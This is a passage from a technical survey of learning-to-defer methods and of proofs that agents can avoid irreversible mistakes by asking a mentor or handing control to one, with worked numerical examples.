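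A system with high accuracy can still make more errors on some groups than on others. One test on detecting abusive tweets measured how much more often a system wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert, but 0.449 for a system that chose between the two by comparing confidence.

### Consistency for a restricted class of models

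In practice, training searches a limited class of models, such as linear rules or networks of a given size, so consistency over all possible functions guarantees little. Mozannar and Sontag describe a population with two groups. The expert is perfect on the larger group, and a linear predictor can handle the smaller group but not both. A predictor trained on everyone fits neither group well. The best system fits its predictor to the smaller group and sends the larger group to the expert.

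In 200 simulated problems with two such groups, their approach beat the confidence comparison by 6.4 percentage points on average, but only with a modified loss that drops the first term wherever the expert was right. The consistent loss only matched the confidence comparison.

Mozannar and colleagues trace the failure to that first term, which penalises the system for putting little weight on the correct answer even when it defers. If the expert is right and the shares are 0.98 on "defer" and 0.01 on the correct answer, the loss is 4.6, although the system has made a good decision. They propose

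−2 · log(q_y + 1{m = y} · q_defer)

which is only 0.02 in the same case, because weight on either option is enough when the expert is right. They prove that this loss is *realizable-consistent*: if some system in the class makes no errors, minimising the surrogate yields a system that makes none. The proof requires that multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant gives another model in the class, as it does for linear models and many neural networks. They could not establish whether their loss was also consistent in the original sense.

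Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is, provided the only cost of deferring is the expert's errors. For costs that include a fee, they replace −log q with 1 − q and obtain both guarantees. They also prove an *H-consistency bound*, which limits how far the true loss can be from the best in the class of models H, given how far the surrogate loss is from its own minimum. If H contains all functions, a system within 0.01 of the surrogate's minimum on a two-answer problem is within 0.03 of the lowest possible true loss. For smaller classes, the bound contains correction terms that can be nonzero even when a perfect system exists, so in deferral, unlike in ordinary classification, such a bound does not imply realizable consistency.

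Mao, Mohri and Zhong tested two new versions on three datasets. The better of the two beat the 2020 loss by 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points, about as much as results varied between runs.

Neither kind of consistency ensures that training finds the minimum. Mozannar and colleagues note that a convex surrogate, which is bowl-shaped and has no false minima, would contradict their hardness theorem if it were realizable-consistent for linear rules. Their own surrogate is not convex, but training with it still reached zero error on their simulated linear problems, so the worst case may be uncommon in practice.

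### Several experts, with fees and advice

With several experts, the system should choose the option whose chance of being right, minus its fee, is highest. If the model is right 80% of the time, a generalist 88% for a fee of 0.03 and a specialist 95% for a fee of 0.12, the net values are 0.80, 0.85 and 0.83, so the system should choose the generalist even though the specialist is more accurate.

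Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extend the guarantees to this setting, but the logarithmic loss no longer works. When two experts are both right and charge nothing, the general formula gives the term for the correct answer a weight of −1, so a logarithmic loss can fall without limit as the share on the correct answer approaches zero. Their theorem therefore requires a loss that stays finite, and for the 1 − q version they prove realizable consistency, ordinary consistency and an H-consistency bound. When the predictor already exists and only the deferral rule must be learned, they prove the same three properties for a choice between two experts, one of which is the predictor, and for more experts under further assumptions.

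An expert's accuracy may also depend on the information it receives. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that chooses an expert and a source of advice together, before it sees the advice. Each expert and each source has a fee. For each expert, the best policy finds the source with the lowest expected loss, including fees, and counts no advice as an option. It then compares the experts.

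A natural way to train such a system is to multiply a loss for the choice of expert by a loss for the choice of advice. Montreuil and colleagues prove that this can fail. In their example, the first expert has an expected cost of 0.10 without advice and 0.90 with it, while the second costs 0.20 either way, so the best choice is the first expert without advice. With exponential losses, the product method ranks experts by 2√(uv), where u and v are an expert's two costs. The first expert scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the method wrongly picks the second. The first expert's score is higher because it includes the cost of using that expert with advice, which the best policy would never do.

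Treating every pair of expert and source as a separate answer restores consistency, but the estimates are noisy when training records lack some of the advice. Montreuil and colleagues reduce the noise by using one expert without advice as a reference, since its result is available on every record. If the reference fails 20% of the time, and another pair fails on 10% of the cases where the reference succeeds and 60% of those where it fails, that pair's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. At one level of fees in a fact-checking test, with three language models as experts and retrieved passages as advice, the average cost was 0.576 with the reference method and 0.584 with separate answers. Montreuil and colleagues also prove a consistency bound for the reference method.

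### Experts with limited time

These guarantees assume that an expert can take any case immediately, for a known fee, and is as reliable in use as in the training records. Mozannar and colleagues allow for an adjustment that caps the share of cases the system defers, but a cap on the average does not prevent overload at busy times. A system limited to deferring 10% of a month's cases could still defer half of those that arrive on one day.

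Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, limit how many cases each expert can take from each batch, such as a day's work. Their system estimates every expert's chance of being right on every case, then uses a solver to assign the whole batch. The limits can change which cases it defers. Suppose an analyst has time for only one of two cases. On the first, the analyst is right with probability 0.99 and the model with probability 0.95. On the second, the probabilities are 0.80 and 0.55. The simple rule would defer both, but the system should defer only the second, because the analyst improves the chance of a correct decision by 0.25 there and by 0.04 on the first. In fraud-detection tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, the method cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods.

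Alves and colleagues also object to training the predictor and the deferral rule together. Joint training improves accuracy in normal conditions by letting the predictor specialise in the cases it keeps, but this leaves it weakest on the cases it would hand over, which it must handle itself if the experts are unavailable. Mozannar and colleagues acknowledge the problem and offer an optional term that trains the predictor on every case, but using it sacrifices realizable consistency. The objection seems decisive for any system whose experts might all be busy at once, as in the San Francisco blackout.

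*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models the queue of posts waiting for human review. It cites figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer each month. Its algorithm sends a post for review when the expected harm from leaving the decision to the machine outweighs the delay that review would add for other posts, which it estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. If there are K types of post and each stays relevant for at most ℓ periods, the algorithm's average regret per period is of order √(Kℓ), while relying on machines or humans alone gives at least order ℓ. With K = 4 and ℓ = 10,000, these are 200 and 10,000, ignoring constants. When the algorithm must also learn how harmful each type is, it reserves a place in the queue for a post whose label would improve later decisions.

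*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model backed by a queue of experts. The best policy defers an answer if its chance of being right is below a threshold, and the threshold falls as the queue grows. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a consultation and 0.03 per round for each waiting case, and the experts finish a case with probability 0.35 per round. The consultation penalty alone would justify deferring answers with less than a 75% chance of being right. With the waiting penalty included, the threshold is at most about 69%, even when the queue is empty. When the queue is full, at eight cases, the system must release the model's answer however unreliable it is, because it has no safe default.

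The system must learn how accurate the model is at each of K confidence levels, but it sees the correct answer only for cases it defers, and only after the wait. If it accepted the model's answers too readily, it would stop receiving the evidence it needs to correct its estimates. Saketos and colleagues therefore use a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until enough reviews come back. Regret is at most of order √(KT), ignoring logarithms, and grows only with log T if the accuracy at each level is clearly above or below the relevant thresholds. They also prove nearly matching lower bounds.

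Their tests show why learning is necessary. They had a language model answer each question 20 times and used the level of agreement as its confidence. On medical exam questions, the larger of the two main models they tested was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. On these questions, a system that treated agreement as the true chance of being right had 20 to 65 times the regret of their best learning method.

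Both queueing models assume that reviewers never err, so they address only whether a correct answer is worth the wait, not the original question of who is better at a given case. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) drops that assumption. Its method learns during operation which agents are good at which tasks, subject to a long-run limit on each agent's workload. Because that limit is an average, a backlog can still form in a busy hour.

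### Experts who are absent or change

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows the set of available experts to change from round to round, as it does when clinicians work shifts. An expert's reliability may also drift, as long as each case's description includes whatever the drift depends on, such as the time. The learner finds out only whether the answer it used was right. Over T rounds, its regret against the best fixed linear rule is of order T^(2/3), or √T if one option is almost always clearly best.

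The proof relies on the strong assumptions that a single linear rule minimises the surrogate in every round and that the full pool of possible experts is known in advance. The algorithm learns a separate set of weights for each expert, so it has no weights for an expert who joins later. Alves and colleagues' system likewise needs past decisions from each analyst before it can estimate that analyst's strengths.

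The learner also has to experiment. In Dang and colleagues' basic algorithm, it has a 10% chance of choosing at random among all answers and available experts in round 1,000, and still a 1% chance in round 1,000,000. Random choices are tolerable when sorting news articles, one of their tests, but not when prescribing drugs.

These systems make long sequences of decisions, but each decision affects later rounds only through the queue and what the learner has found out. Saketos and colleagues draw each new case independently of past decisions, and Dang and colleagues assume that the whole sequence of cases is fixed before the learner's first choice. In both models, a patient the system misdiagnoses cannot return later in a worse condition.

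## Proofs about asking a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

Two papers led by Benjamin Plaut at the University of California, Berkeley, study a learner whose mistakes can end the run or spoil everything that follows. In the models of deferral above, a wrong decision causes one loss and has little effect on the next case. The papers prove that a learner who can ask a mentor can do almost as well as the mentor, while asking in a smaller share of rounds as the number of rounds grows. This requires that the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and that the learner can recognise unfamiliar situations.

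### Survival as a product of chances

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, which appeared in its final form at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, treats every payoff as a probability. In round t the learner observes a situation x_t and takes an action y_t. The payoff μ_t(x_t, y_t) is the chance that this action avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through the whole run is the product

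μ_1(x_1, y_1) · μ_2(x_2, y_2) · … · μ_T(x_T, y_T)

A single payoff of 0.1 limits this product to 0.1, however good the others are.

Plaut and colleagues assume that the learner never observes a payoff, because in reality people can see whether a catastrophe occurred but not how likely it was. A driver who runs a red light and gets home safely can't tell whether the risk was 1% or 50%. The learner gets all its information from the mentor, who has a fixed policy π^m. When the learner asks in situation x, it sees the mentor's action π^m(x) and takes it.

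Regret is the logarithm of the mentor's chance of survival minus the logarithm of the learner's. If the mentor would survive with probability 0.99 and the learner with probability 0.96, regret is log(0.99/0.96), or about 0.03. The logarithm matters when even the mentor is unlikely to survive. If the mentor's chance is 0.001 and the learner's is 0.000001, the difference between the two probabilities is less than 0.001, but the logarithmic regret is 6.9.

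Low regret does not make the learner safe if the mentor isn't. A mentor who runs a one-in-a-million risk of an irreversible mistake in every round has a 37% chance of getting through a million rounds without one. A learner with a regret of 0.03 then has a 36% chance, which counts as a success under the theorem. Plaut and colleagues reply that a high-stakes system should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to build the system. That is reasonable advice, but it means that any safety the theorem guarantees comes from the mentor.

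### Local generalization

Local generalization, the assumption that lets the learner reuse the mentor's answers in similar situations, says that for any two situations x and x′,

|μ_t(x, π^m(x)) − μ_t(x, π^m(x′))| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Both payoffs on the left are chances of survival in the same situation x, one if the learner does what the mentor would do in x and the other if it does what the mentor would do in x′. Suppose L is 0.5, x and x′ are 0.02 apart, and the mentor's own choice in x is safe with probability 0.9999. The mentor's action for x′ is then safe in x with probability at least 0.9999 − 0.01 = 0.9899. A 1% risk is too high for a learner that will face thousands of such rounds, so it may reuse the mentor's actions only between situations that are much closer together.

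If the mentor always chooses the best action, the Lipschitz assumption implies local generalization with 2L in place of L. Moving between x and x′ changes the payoff of any action by at most L times the distance between them. The mentor's action in x′ is at least as good there as any other, so taking it in x gives a payoff at most 2L times the distance below that of the mentor's action in x.

Plaut and colleagues also prove that the learner needs some assumption of this kind. In their example, each situation is a point on the line from 0 to 1, the mentor takes action 1 only inside one short, hidden stretch of that line, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. With a million rounds, 1,000 queries and about 31,600 places where the stretch could be, the learner's queries have at most a 3% chance of finding it, although about 32 of the million situations fall inside it. Someone walking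 near a cliff edge faces payoffs of this sort, unless the situation is encoded so that the two sides of the edge are far apart.

### Why a few queries are not enough in general

Local generalization alone is not enough either. The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, with the danger greatest at the midpoint. With f sections, the payoff of the dangerous action at the midpoint is 1 − L/(2f). Both actions are perfectly safe at the borders, so the safe action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. A learner that queries the mentor in one section therefore learns nothing about the others.

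With L = 1, a million rounds, 1,000 queries and 31,600 sections, the learner must guess in about 97% of the sections, and it guesses wrong in half of those. Each wrong guess adds about 0.000008 to the risk on average, and the learner makes about 484,000 of them, so its chance of survival is about 2%. With a hundred million rounds, 10,000 queries and a million sections, its chance of survival is about one in 240,000. The mentor is certain to survive in both cases.

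The number of sections must be between the number of queries and the number of rounds. If there are as many sections as rounds, the danger in each is so small that even a learner that is always wrong survives with probability at least e^(−L/2), which is about 61% for L = 1.

Plaut and colleagues conclude that any learner whose queries to its mentor grow sublinearly over time has unbounded regret in the worst case. This holds even if situations arrive purely at random and the payoffs never change. So in general, a learner must keep asking at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe.

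### Mentors whose behaviour is learnable

The argument depends on a mentor whose actions in different sections are unrelated. The positive results assume instead that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. They use two measures of simplicity.

One is the VC dimension from the results on abstention, which measures how freely the policies in a class can combine answers across situations. In the negative result it equals the number of sections, so it grows without limit as T grows. The other, the *Littlestone dimension*, is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner when some policy in the class is correct and the learner sees the right answer after every round.

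Situations are *smoothed* if each one is drawn from a probability distribution that the adversary chooses, and that distribution gives no region more than 1/σ times its probability under a uniform distribution. With σ = 0.01, a region that covers a thousandth of the space can get at most 10% of the probability.

Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and the rate of queries go to zero as T grows if the Littlestone dimension is finite, or if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are smoothed. Ordinary online learning, where no mistake is catastrophic, is possible under either of the same conditions. Given local generalization, access to a mentor therefore keeps these classes learnable when mistakes can be catastrophic.

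Some classes are learnable with a mentor even though they fail both conditions. Cut-offs on a line, for example, have infinite Littlestone dimension, since an adversary can force unlimited errors. A separate algorithm divides the line into short intervals and asks once in each. When an interval has been in use for a set number of rounds, the algorithm splits it in half and asks in any half that still lacks an answer. With L = 1 and a million rounds, one setting of the algorithm adds at most 0.004 to the chance of catastrophe and asks in at most 16% of rounds. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether every class of finite VC dimension is learnable with a mentor when an adversary picks the exact situations.

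### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

The main algorithm combines an ordinary online learner, called the default learner here, with a test of familiarity. It has a distance threshold ε and goes through these steps in each round:

1. The default learner proposes an action. It keeps a weight for each candidate policy and follows one at random, in proportion to weight.
2. The algorithm searches its past queries for those where the mentor took the proposed action, and measures the distance to the nearest.
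3. If that distance is at most ε, the algorithm takes the proposed action.
4. If the distance is greater, or there is no such query, the algorithm asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.

The algorithm also asks the mentor at random, with the same small probability in every round, to train the default learner. After each of these queries, candidate policies that disagree with the mentor's answer lose weight. The default learner learns only from these random queries because the proof requires its training rounds to be a fair sample of all rounds.

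The table below shows six rounds of the algorithm. Each situation is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly something obstructs a junction. The mentor goes when the number is below 0.55 and stops when it is above. The default learner wrongly puts the cut-off at 0.70, and no random query corrects it during these rounds. The threshold ε is 0.1.

| Round | Situation | Default proposes | Nearest query with that answer | Distance | What the algorithm does |
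|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | go | none | – | asks; mentor goes |
| 2 | 0.27 | go | 0.20 | 0.07 | goes |
| 3 | 0.50 | go | 0.20 | 0.30 | asks; mentor goes |
| 4 | 0.80 | stop | none | – | asks; mentor stops |
| 5 | 0.58 | go | 0.50 | 0.08 | goes (mentor would stop) |
| 6 | 0.65 | go | 0.50 | 0.15 | asks; mentor stops |

In round 5 the algorithm makes a mistake by going at 0.58. The mentor chose to go at 0.50, so by local generalization this mistake lowers the chance of survival by at most 0.08 · L. In round 6 the default learner wrongly proposes "go" again, but the nearest input where the mentor chose "go" is too far away, so the algorithm asks.

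The algorithm counts only past queries in which the mentor chose the action it now proposes. Suppose the next situation were 0.62 and the proposed action were "go". The closest past query, at 0.65, would be only 0.03 away, but the mentor stopped there, so it is no evidence that going is safe. The closest query in which the mentor chose "go" would be 0.12 away, so the algorithm would ask again.

The proof multiplies the number of mistakes by the most risk each can add. The default learner keeps mistakes rare, and the familiarity test limits the risk from each one. For situations with one feature and a million rounds, the recommended threshold is 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the default learner makes about 32 mistakes, which together add about 0.03 to the risk when L = 1. For a hundred million rounds, the threshold is 0.0001 and the learner makes about 100 mistakes, which together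 add about 0.01. The total added risk therefore falls as the run gets longer.

Neither part would be enough alone. A learner that only copied the nearest answer might err in half of all rounds, and 500,000 errors, each with up to a 0.001 chance of causing a catastrophe, could make one almost certain. A default learner without a familiarity test would make few mistakes, but any of them could be catastrophic.

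The familiarity test needs the correct distance to the nearest relevant query in every round. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that this is like requiring a perfect detector of out-of-distribution situations, which nobody knows how to build. The guarantee is also sensitive to errors in the detector. In the million-round example, suppose the detector reports a distance of 0.001 for one of the 32 mistakes when the true distance is 0.5. That mistake alone can add 0.5 to the risk, about 16 times what all 32 together were supposed to add.

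The assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class is equally strong when the mentor is human. Nobody can specify a class that is certain to contain a particular surgeon's policy. A very broad class is more likely to contain it, but also has a larger dimension, which allows more mistakes. If the class is too narrow, and its closest policy disagrees with the mentor in 1% of rounds, the default learner can make 10,000 mistakes in a million rounds instead of 32. If each mistake carries a risk of up to 0.001, they could reduce the chance of survival to about one in 22,000.

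The mentor must also give the same answer whenever the same situation recurs. Two doctors who act as the mentor on different shifts break this requirement if they treat the same case differently, unless the description of each case includes who is on duty.

Computation is a further obstacle. When the VC dimension is d, one version of the default learner keeps weights for up to (41T)^d candidate policies over T rounds. For a million rounds, that is 41 million policies if d is 1 and about 1.7 × 10^15 if d is 2. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

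### Earning reward in a world with traps

A learner that only has to avoid catastrophe need not accomplish anything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, adds a reward between 0 and 1 in every round. The learner acts in a Markov decision process that may have infinitely many states, some of which may be traps, and it is never reset. Earlier guarantees for learners with a mentor in environments with traps and no resets, including Kosoy's, covered only finitely many states.

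Local generalization now applies to the transition to the next state. If the learner copies the mentor's action from a state at distance δ, the probability of landing in any given set of next states changes by at most L · δ. Plaut and colleagues then build their proof from three *reductions*, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

The first reduction adapts an ordinary learner, which sees the mentor's action after every round, to see it in only k of the T rounds on average, chosen at random. Each observed round stands for T/k rounds, so the expected number of mistakes is at most T/k times the limit for k fully observed rounds. With a million rounds, of which 31,600 are observed, a limit of 10 mistakes becomes about 316.

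The mentor's policy must be in the known class because the usual bound for online learners, of order √T mistakes, is too weak here. The number of queries stays sublinear only if the threshold ε shrinks no faster than T^(−1/n), where n is the number of features. With √T mistakes, the bound on total damage would then not go to zero for two or more features. If the policy is in the class, the number of mistakes in T fully observed rounds is at most the Littlestone dimension or, for smoothed situations and VC dimension d, of order d log T + 1/σ.

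The next reduction adds the familiarity test, which turns a learner that makes few mistakes into one that avoids catastrophe. The last reduction uses the result about avoiding catastrophe to prove one about earning reward, without changing the algorithm.

A car that never leaves its parking space avoids catastrophe but earns nothing, and the guarantee rules out this kind of learner if the mentor would drive. The algorithm never observes payoffs, so its behaviour cannot depend on them, and its guarantee holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization. Plaut and colleagues can therefore choose payoffs unrelated to danger. They pick any set of states and let the payoff be the probability that the next state is in that set. The guarantee then implies that the learner reaches the set almost as often as the mentor would. Since this is true of every set, including those with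 high reward, the learner has to go more or less where the mentor goes.

To turn this into a bound on lost reward, the proof splits regret into two parts. Write s_t for the learner's state in round t, a_t for its action, s_t^m for the state the mentor would have reached, and r for the reward. Then, taking averages over chance events,

state-based regret = Σ r(s_t^m, π^m(s_t^m)) − Σ r(s_t, π^m(s_t))

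action-based regret = Σ r(s_t, π^m(s_t)) − Σ r(s_t, a_t)

State-based regret measures how much worse the learner's states are than the mentor's, if the mentor chose the actions in both. Action-based regret measures how much worse the learner's actions are than the mentor's in the learner's states. Adding the two cancels the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the learner's states, which leaves the mentor's total reward minus the learner's.

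Suppose a learner receives a reward of 1 for every round in which it drives a car properly, but it wrecks the car in round 3 of 100 and receives nothing for that round. The mentor would have received 1 in that round, so the action-based regret is 1. No action in a wrecked car earns a reward, so the loss of 97 over the remaining 97 rounds is entirely state-based.

Action-based regret is at most the number of mistakes. State-based regret is at most T times the bound on total risk from the previous problem. In the million-round example with one feature, the risk bound is about 0.03, so in any round the learner's chance of being in a given set of states is at most about 0.03 lower than the mentor's. The learner therefore loses at most about 0.03 in reward per round, or 30,000 over the run.

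For n features, regret and the number of queries both grow as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

up to other factors. Regret is also proportional to L and to d log T + 1/σ. The number of queries also depends on d, on 1/σ and on D^n, where D is the largest distance between any two situations the learner meets. The exponent is below 1 for every n, so the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's and the share of rounds with a query goes to zero. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first proof that an agent can earn high reward and become self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded and high-stakes environment without resets.

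### The curse of dimensionality

With more than a few features, the guarantee takes effect only over extremely long runs. The table below shows both bounds as a share of rounds, and the number of rounds needed to reduce that share to 1%. Both calculations ignore all constants and other factors.

| Features (n) | Share at a million rounds | Share at a billion rounds | Rounds needed for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
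| 1 | 3% | 0.6% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 3% | 10^12 |
| 5 | 32% | 18% | 10^24 |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 10^44 |
| 100 | 93% | 90% | 10^404 |

The cause is the *curse of dimensionality*, the exponential growth in the number of examples needed as features are added. With n features, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε^n queries to have a past query within a distance ε of every situation. If ε is 0.001, that is about 1,000 queries for one feature and 10^30 for ten.

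The algorithm has to use a looser threshold when there are more features. For ten features and a million rounds, ε is 0.28, so if each feature runs from 0 to 1, the algorithm treats quite different situations as familiar. A single mistake can then reduce the chance of survival by 0.28 if L is 1. Even so, covering the space takes about 285,000 queries, and training the default learner takes about 534,000.

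The omitted factors weaken the bounds further. At a million rounds, log T is about 14, which raises the regret bound for one feature from 3% to 44% of rounds, even with L and d equal to 1. For ten features the bound exceeds T, so it guarantees nothing, since no learner can lose more than 1 per round. The factor D^n also weakens the query bound, since it can be as large as 100,000 for ten features that run from 0 to 1. These are worst-case limits, and a real learner might do far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

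The danger of irreparable errors may not be the cause of these weak bounds. Plaut and colleagues point out that a 2012 result by Ortner and Ryabko has the same exponent for infinite environments in which every error is recoverable. They suggest giving the learner an initial set of examples, so that its queries to the mentor need not cover the whole space. Their learner starts with no examples and learns nothing from its own experience, so a near miss does not change its behaviour.

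### A mentor who always answers

The theorems assume that the mentor answers every query before the learner has to act. The algorithm does not specify what to do if the mentor does not reply. Plaut and colleagues recognise that a mentor may not always be available and leave that case to future work.

The mentor's workload also falls less than the term "self-sufficient" implies. Queries about unfamiliar situations become rarer as the learner covers the space, but the random queries that train the default learner continue at the same rate until the end of the run. That rate is lower if the learner is set up for a longer run. In a run of a million one-second rounds, which takes just under 12 days, a learner with one feature sends the mentor a random query about every 32 seconds throughout. With ten features, it sends one about every two seconds.

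The algorithm also needs T in advance to set ε and the rate of random queries. Plaut and colleagues say that a standard "doubling trick" removes this requirement. The algorithm starts with T set for a short run, and each time a run ends, it restarts with T doubled. This works for ordinary sublinear regret because later runs make the losses from earlier ones negligible. But the bounds on the risk of catastrophe in successive runs add up to a fixed amount, set mainly by the first and shortest runs, so the total no longer goes to zero. When the total running time is unknown, a long first run can keep this amount small but requires more queries at the start.

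## Proofs about Bayesian agents that hand control to a mentor

The mentor algorithm of Plaut and colleagues uses distance to judge how unfamiliar a situation is, but a Bayesian agent needs no measure of distance. It keeps a list of *world models*, rules that give the probability of each observation and reward after any history of events. Each model has a weight that measures how plausible it is, and the starting weights are the agent's *prior*. After each round, the agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability that the model gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. For example, if the agent has two models with weights of 0.5 each, and they gave probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to what happened, their new weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

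An agent cannot determine what an untried action does from its experience with safe actions. Suppose one model predicts that pulling a lever is harmless, while another predicts that it wrecks the machine, and the two are otherwise identical. If their weights start at 0.9 and 0.1, they will be the same after a million rounds in which nobody pulls the lever, because both models predict those rounds equally well. Several theorists have therefore designed agents that hand over to a mentor while models like the second have non-negligible weight. If the mentor pulls the lever and the machine survives, the second model's weight drops to zero, and the agent can pull the lever too.

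### Why an agent that tries everything destroys itself

The agent could instead pull the lever to find out. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that exploring this way is ruinous for any *asymptotically optimal* agent. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, its expected future reward approaches the most that any policy could earn from the agent's current position. This is a weak requirement, since an agent in a trap meets it if no policy could do better from there.

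Suppose such an agent has pulled the lever ten times and never will again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but pays the maximum reward forever after the eleventh pull. In that environment the agent would never receive that reward, so it is not asymptotically optimal. The same argument applies after a hundred pulls, and to any other course of action, so the agent must keep trying everything as long as the opportunity recurs. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 10,000 attempts is less than one in 20,000.

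Under the theorem, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, so an asymptotically optimal agent avoids destroying itself only if it loses all means of doing so. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that has lost them "incapacitated". The label would be odd for a chess program, but an agent in the real world without any means of self-destruction can do very little, since even a pen gives a person such means. The proof assumes that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring. The known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption.

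An agent that simply maximises expected reward under its current weights may stop exploring. In one of their examples, action 0 always earns 0.5, while action 1 earns 0 until some unknown round and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability one half to that round never coming, and each round's reward counts 10% less than the previous round's. On a scale where a reward of 1 in every round is worth 1, trying action 1 once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. If action 1 still earns nothing in round 100, another attempt is worth less than 0.46, so the agent takes action 0 from then on. This is prudent, but the agent will never find out whether action 1 has started to earn 1.

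Cohen and colleagues' own agent, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor and is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from watching. The prior contains a finite amount of uncertainty, so the probability of handing over goes to zero. If there are 20 bits to learn, for example, the agent can gain a tenth of a bit from the mentor at most 200 times on average. In the limit, Mentee gets at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position. On a simulated grid with traps, it handed over on about 6.7% of steps and outperformed its mentor, who avoided traps but otherwise moved at random.

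Mentee's exploration is as safe as its mentor. Its other actions lack this protection because, between handovers, Mentee takes whichever action its models rate highest, and those models may be wrong about an action nobody has tried.

### Delegating until an action is known to be safe

Kosoy closes this gap for a finite world by using the adviser's behaviour as evidence of safety. The adviser must be "sane", which means they never take an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, have at least some small probability of taking a best long-term action. The agent starts with N hypotheses, one of them true. Each describes both how the world responds to actions and how the adviser behaves.

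At regular intervals, the agent samples a hypothesis with probability proportional to its weight and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. Before each action, it checks all the remaining hypotheses. If, under at least one of them, the adviser would never take that action in this state, the agent delegates. Otherwise it acts, because an action that a sane adviser sometimes takes cannot lead into a trap.

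In Kosoy's two-state world, either action a or action b leads to a trap. Under one hypothesis the adviser always takes a, and under the other it always takes b. Neither action passes the check at first, so the agent delegates. The adviser takes a, which rules out the second hypothesis, and the agent can take a by itself from then on.

In larger problems the agent also discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η, since it would otherwise delegate to guard against very unlikely hypotheses. It may discard the true hypothesis, but with N hypotheses the chance of that is at most η(N − 1), averaged over the hypotheses, or 1% for two hypotheses and a threshold of 0.01. The threshold also limits the number of delegations, because each one yields a minimum amount of information on average and the agent has only ln N units to gain.

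Kosoy discounts future reward by a factor γ per round, so 1/(1 − γ) serves as the horizon. Regret grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations as the horizon to the power 1/4. For a horizon of a hundred million rounds, ignoring constants, the agent loses 1% of the possible reward and delegates about 100 times. Regret is measured against the best possible policy from the start of the run rather than the adviser, so an agent with a sane but mediocre adviser ends up performing far better than the adviser.

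The main weakness of these results is that they require a finite list of hypotheses. Both bounds grow at least as fast as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so having 100 hypotheses multiplies them by at least 1,000. The regret bound then exceeds the total reward available over a hundred million rounds, and falls to 1% of the available reward only at a horizon of about 10^20 rounds. Even 100 hypotheses is very few for a world of any complexity. The number of states and actions must also be finite, and the designer has to fix the discount factor in advance.

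### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of world models in which the outcome of an action may depend on the entire history, and no state has to recur. Their agent takes its models in order of weight, most plausible first, until together they hold more than a share β of the total weight. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across those models.

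| World model | Weight | Value of familiar plan | Value of novel plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Here the novel plan has the higher average value, 0.68 against 0.58, so an ordinary Bayesian agent would choose it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers models 1 and 2. It finds a worst case of 0.55 for the familiar plan and 0.20 for the novel one, so it chooses the familiar plan.

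Such an agent would rarely learn anything new alone, so it has a rule for when to ask the mentor. In each round it draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, with probability proportional to their weights, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It asks if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. For example, if the mentor's value is 0.80, the agent's worst-case value is 0.55 and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent asks with probability 12.5%. It also asks whenever every plan has a worst case of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking goes to zero and that the agent's prospects become at least as good as the mentor's.

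The safety result depends on impostor models. For any event that has never happened, such as the release of a toxic gas, consider a model that matches the true world until the event happens and then pays zero forever. Experience cannot separate the two models before the event. If β is high enough, the impostor stays among the models that the agent plans for, and any plan that causes the event has a worst case of zero. The agent therefore chooses another plan or asks the mentor. The probability that it never causes the event before the mentor does is at least

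1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

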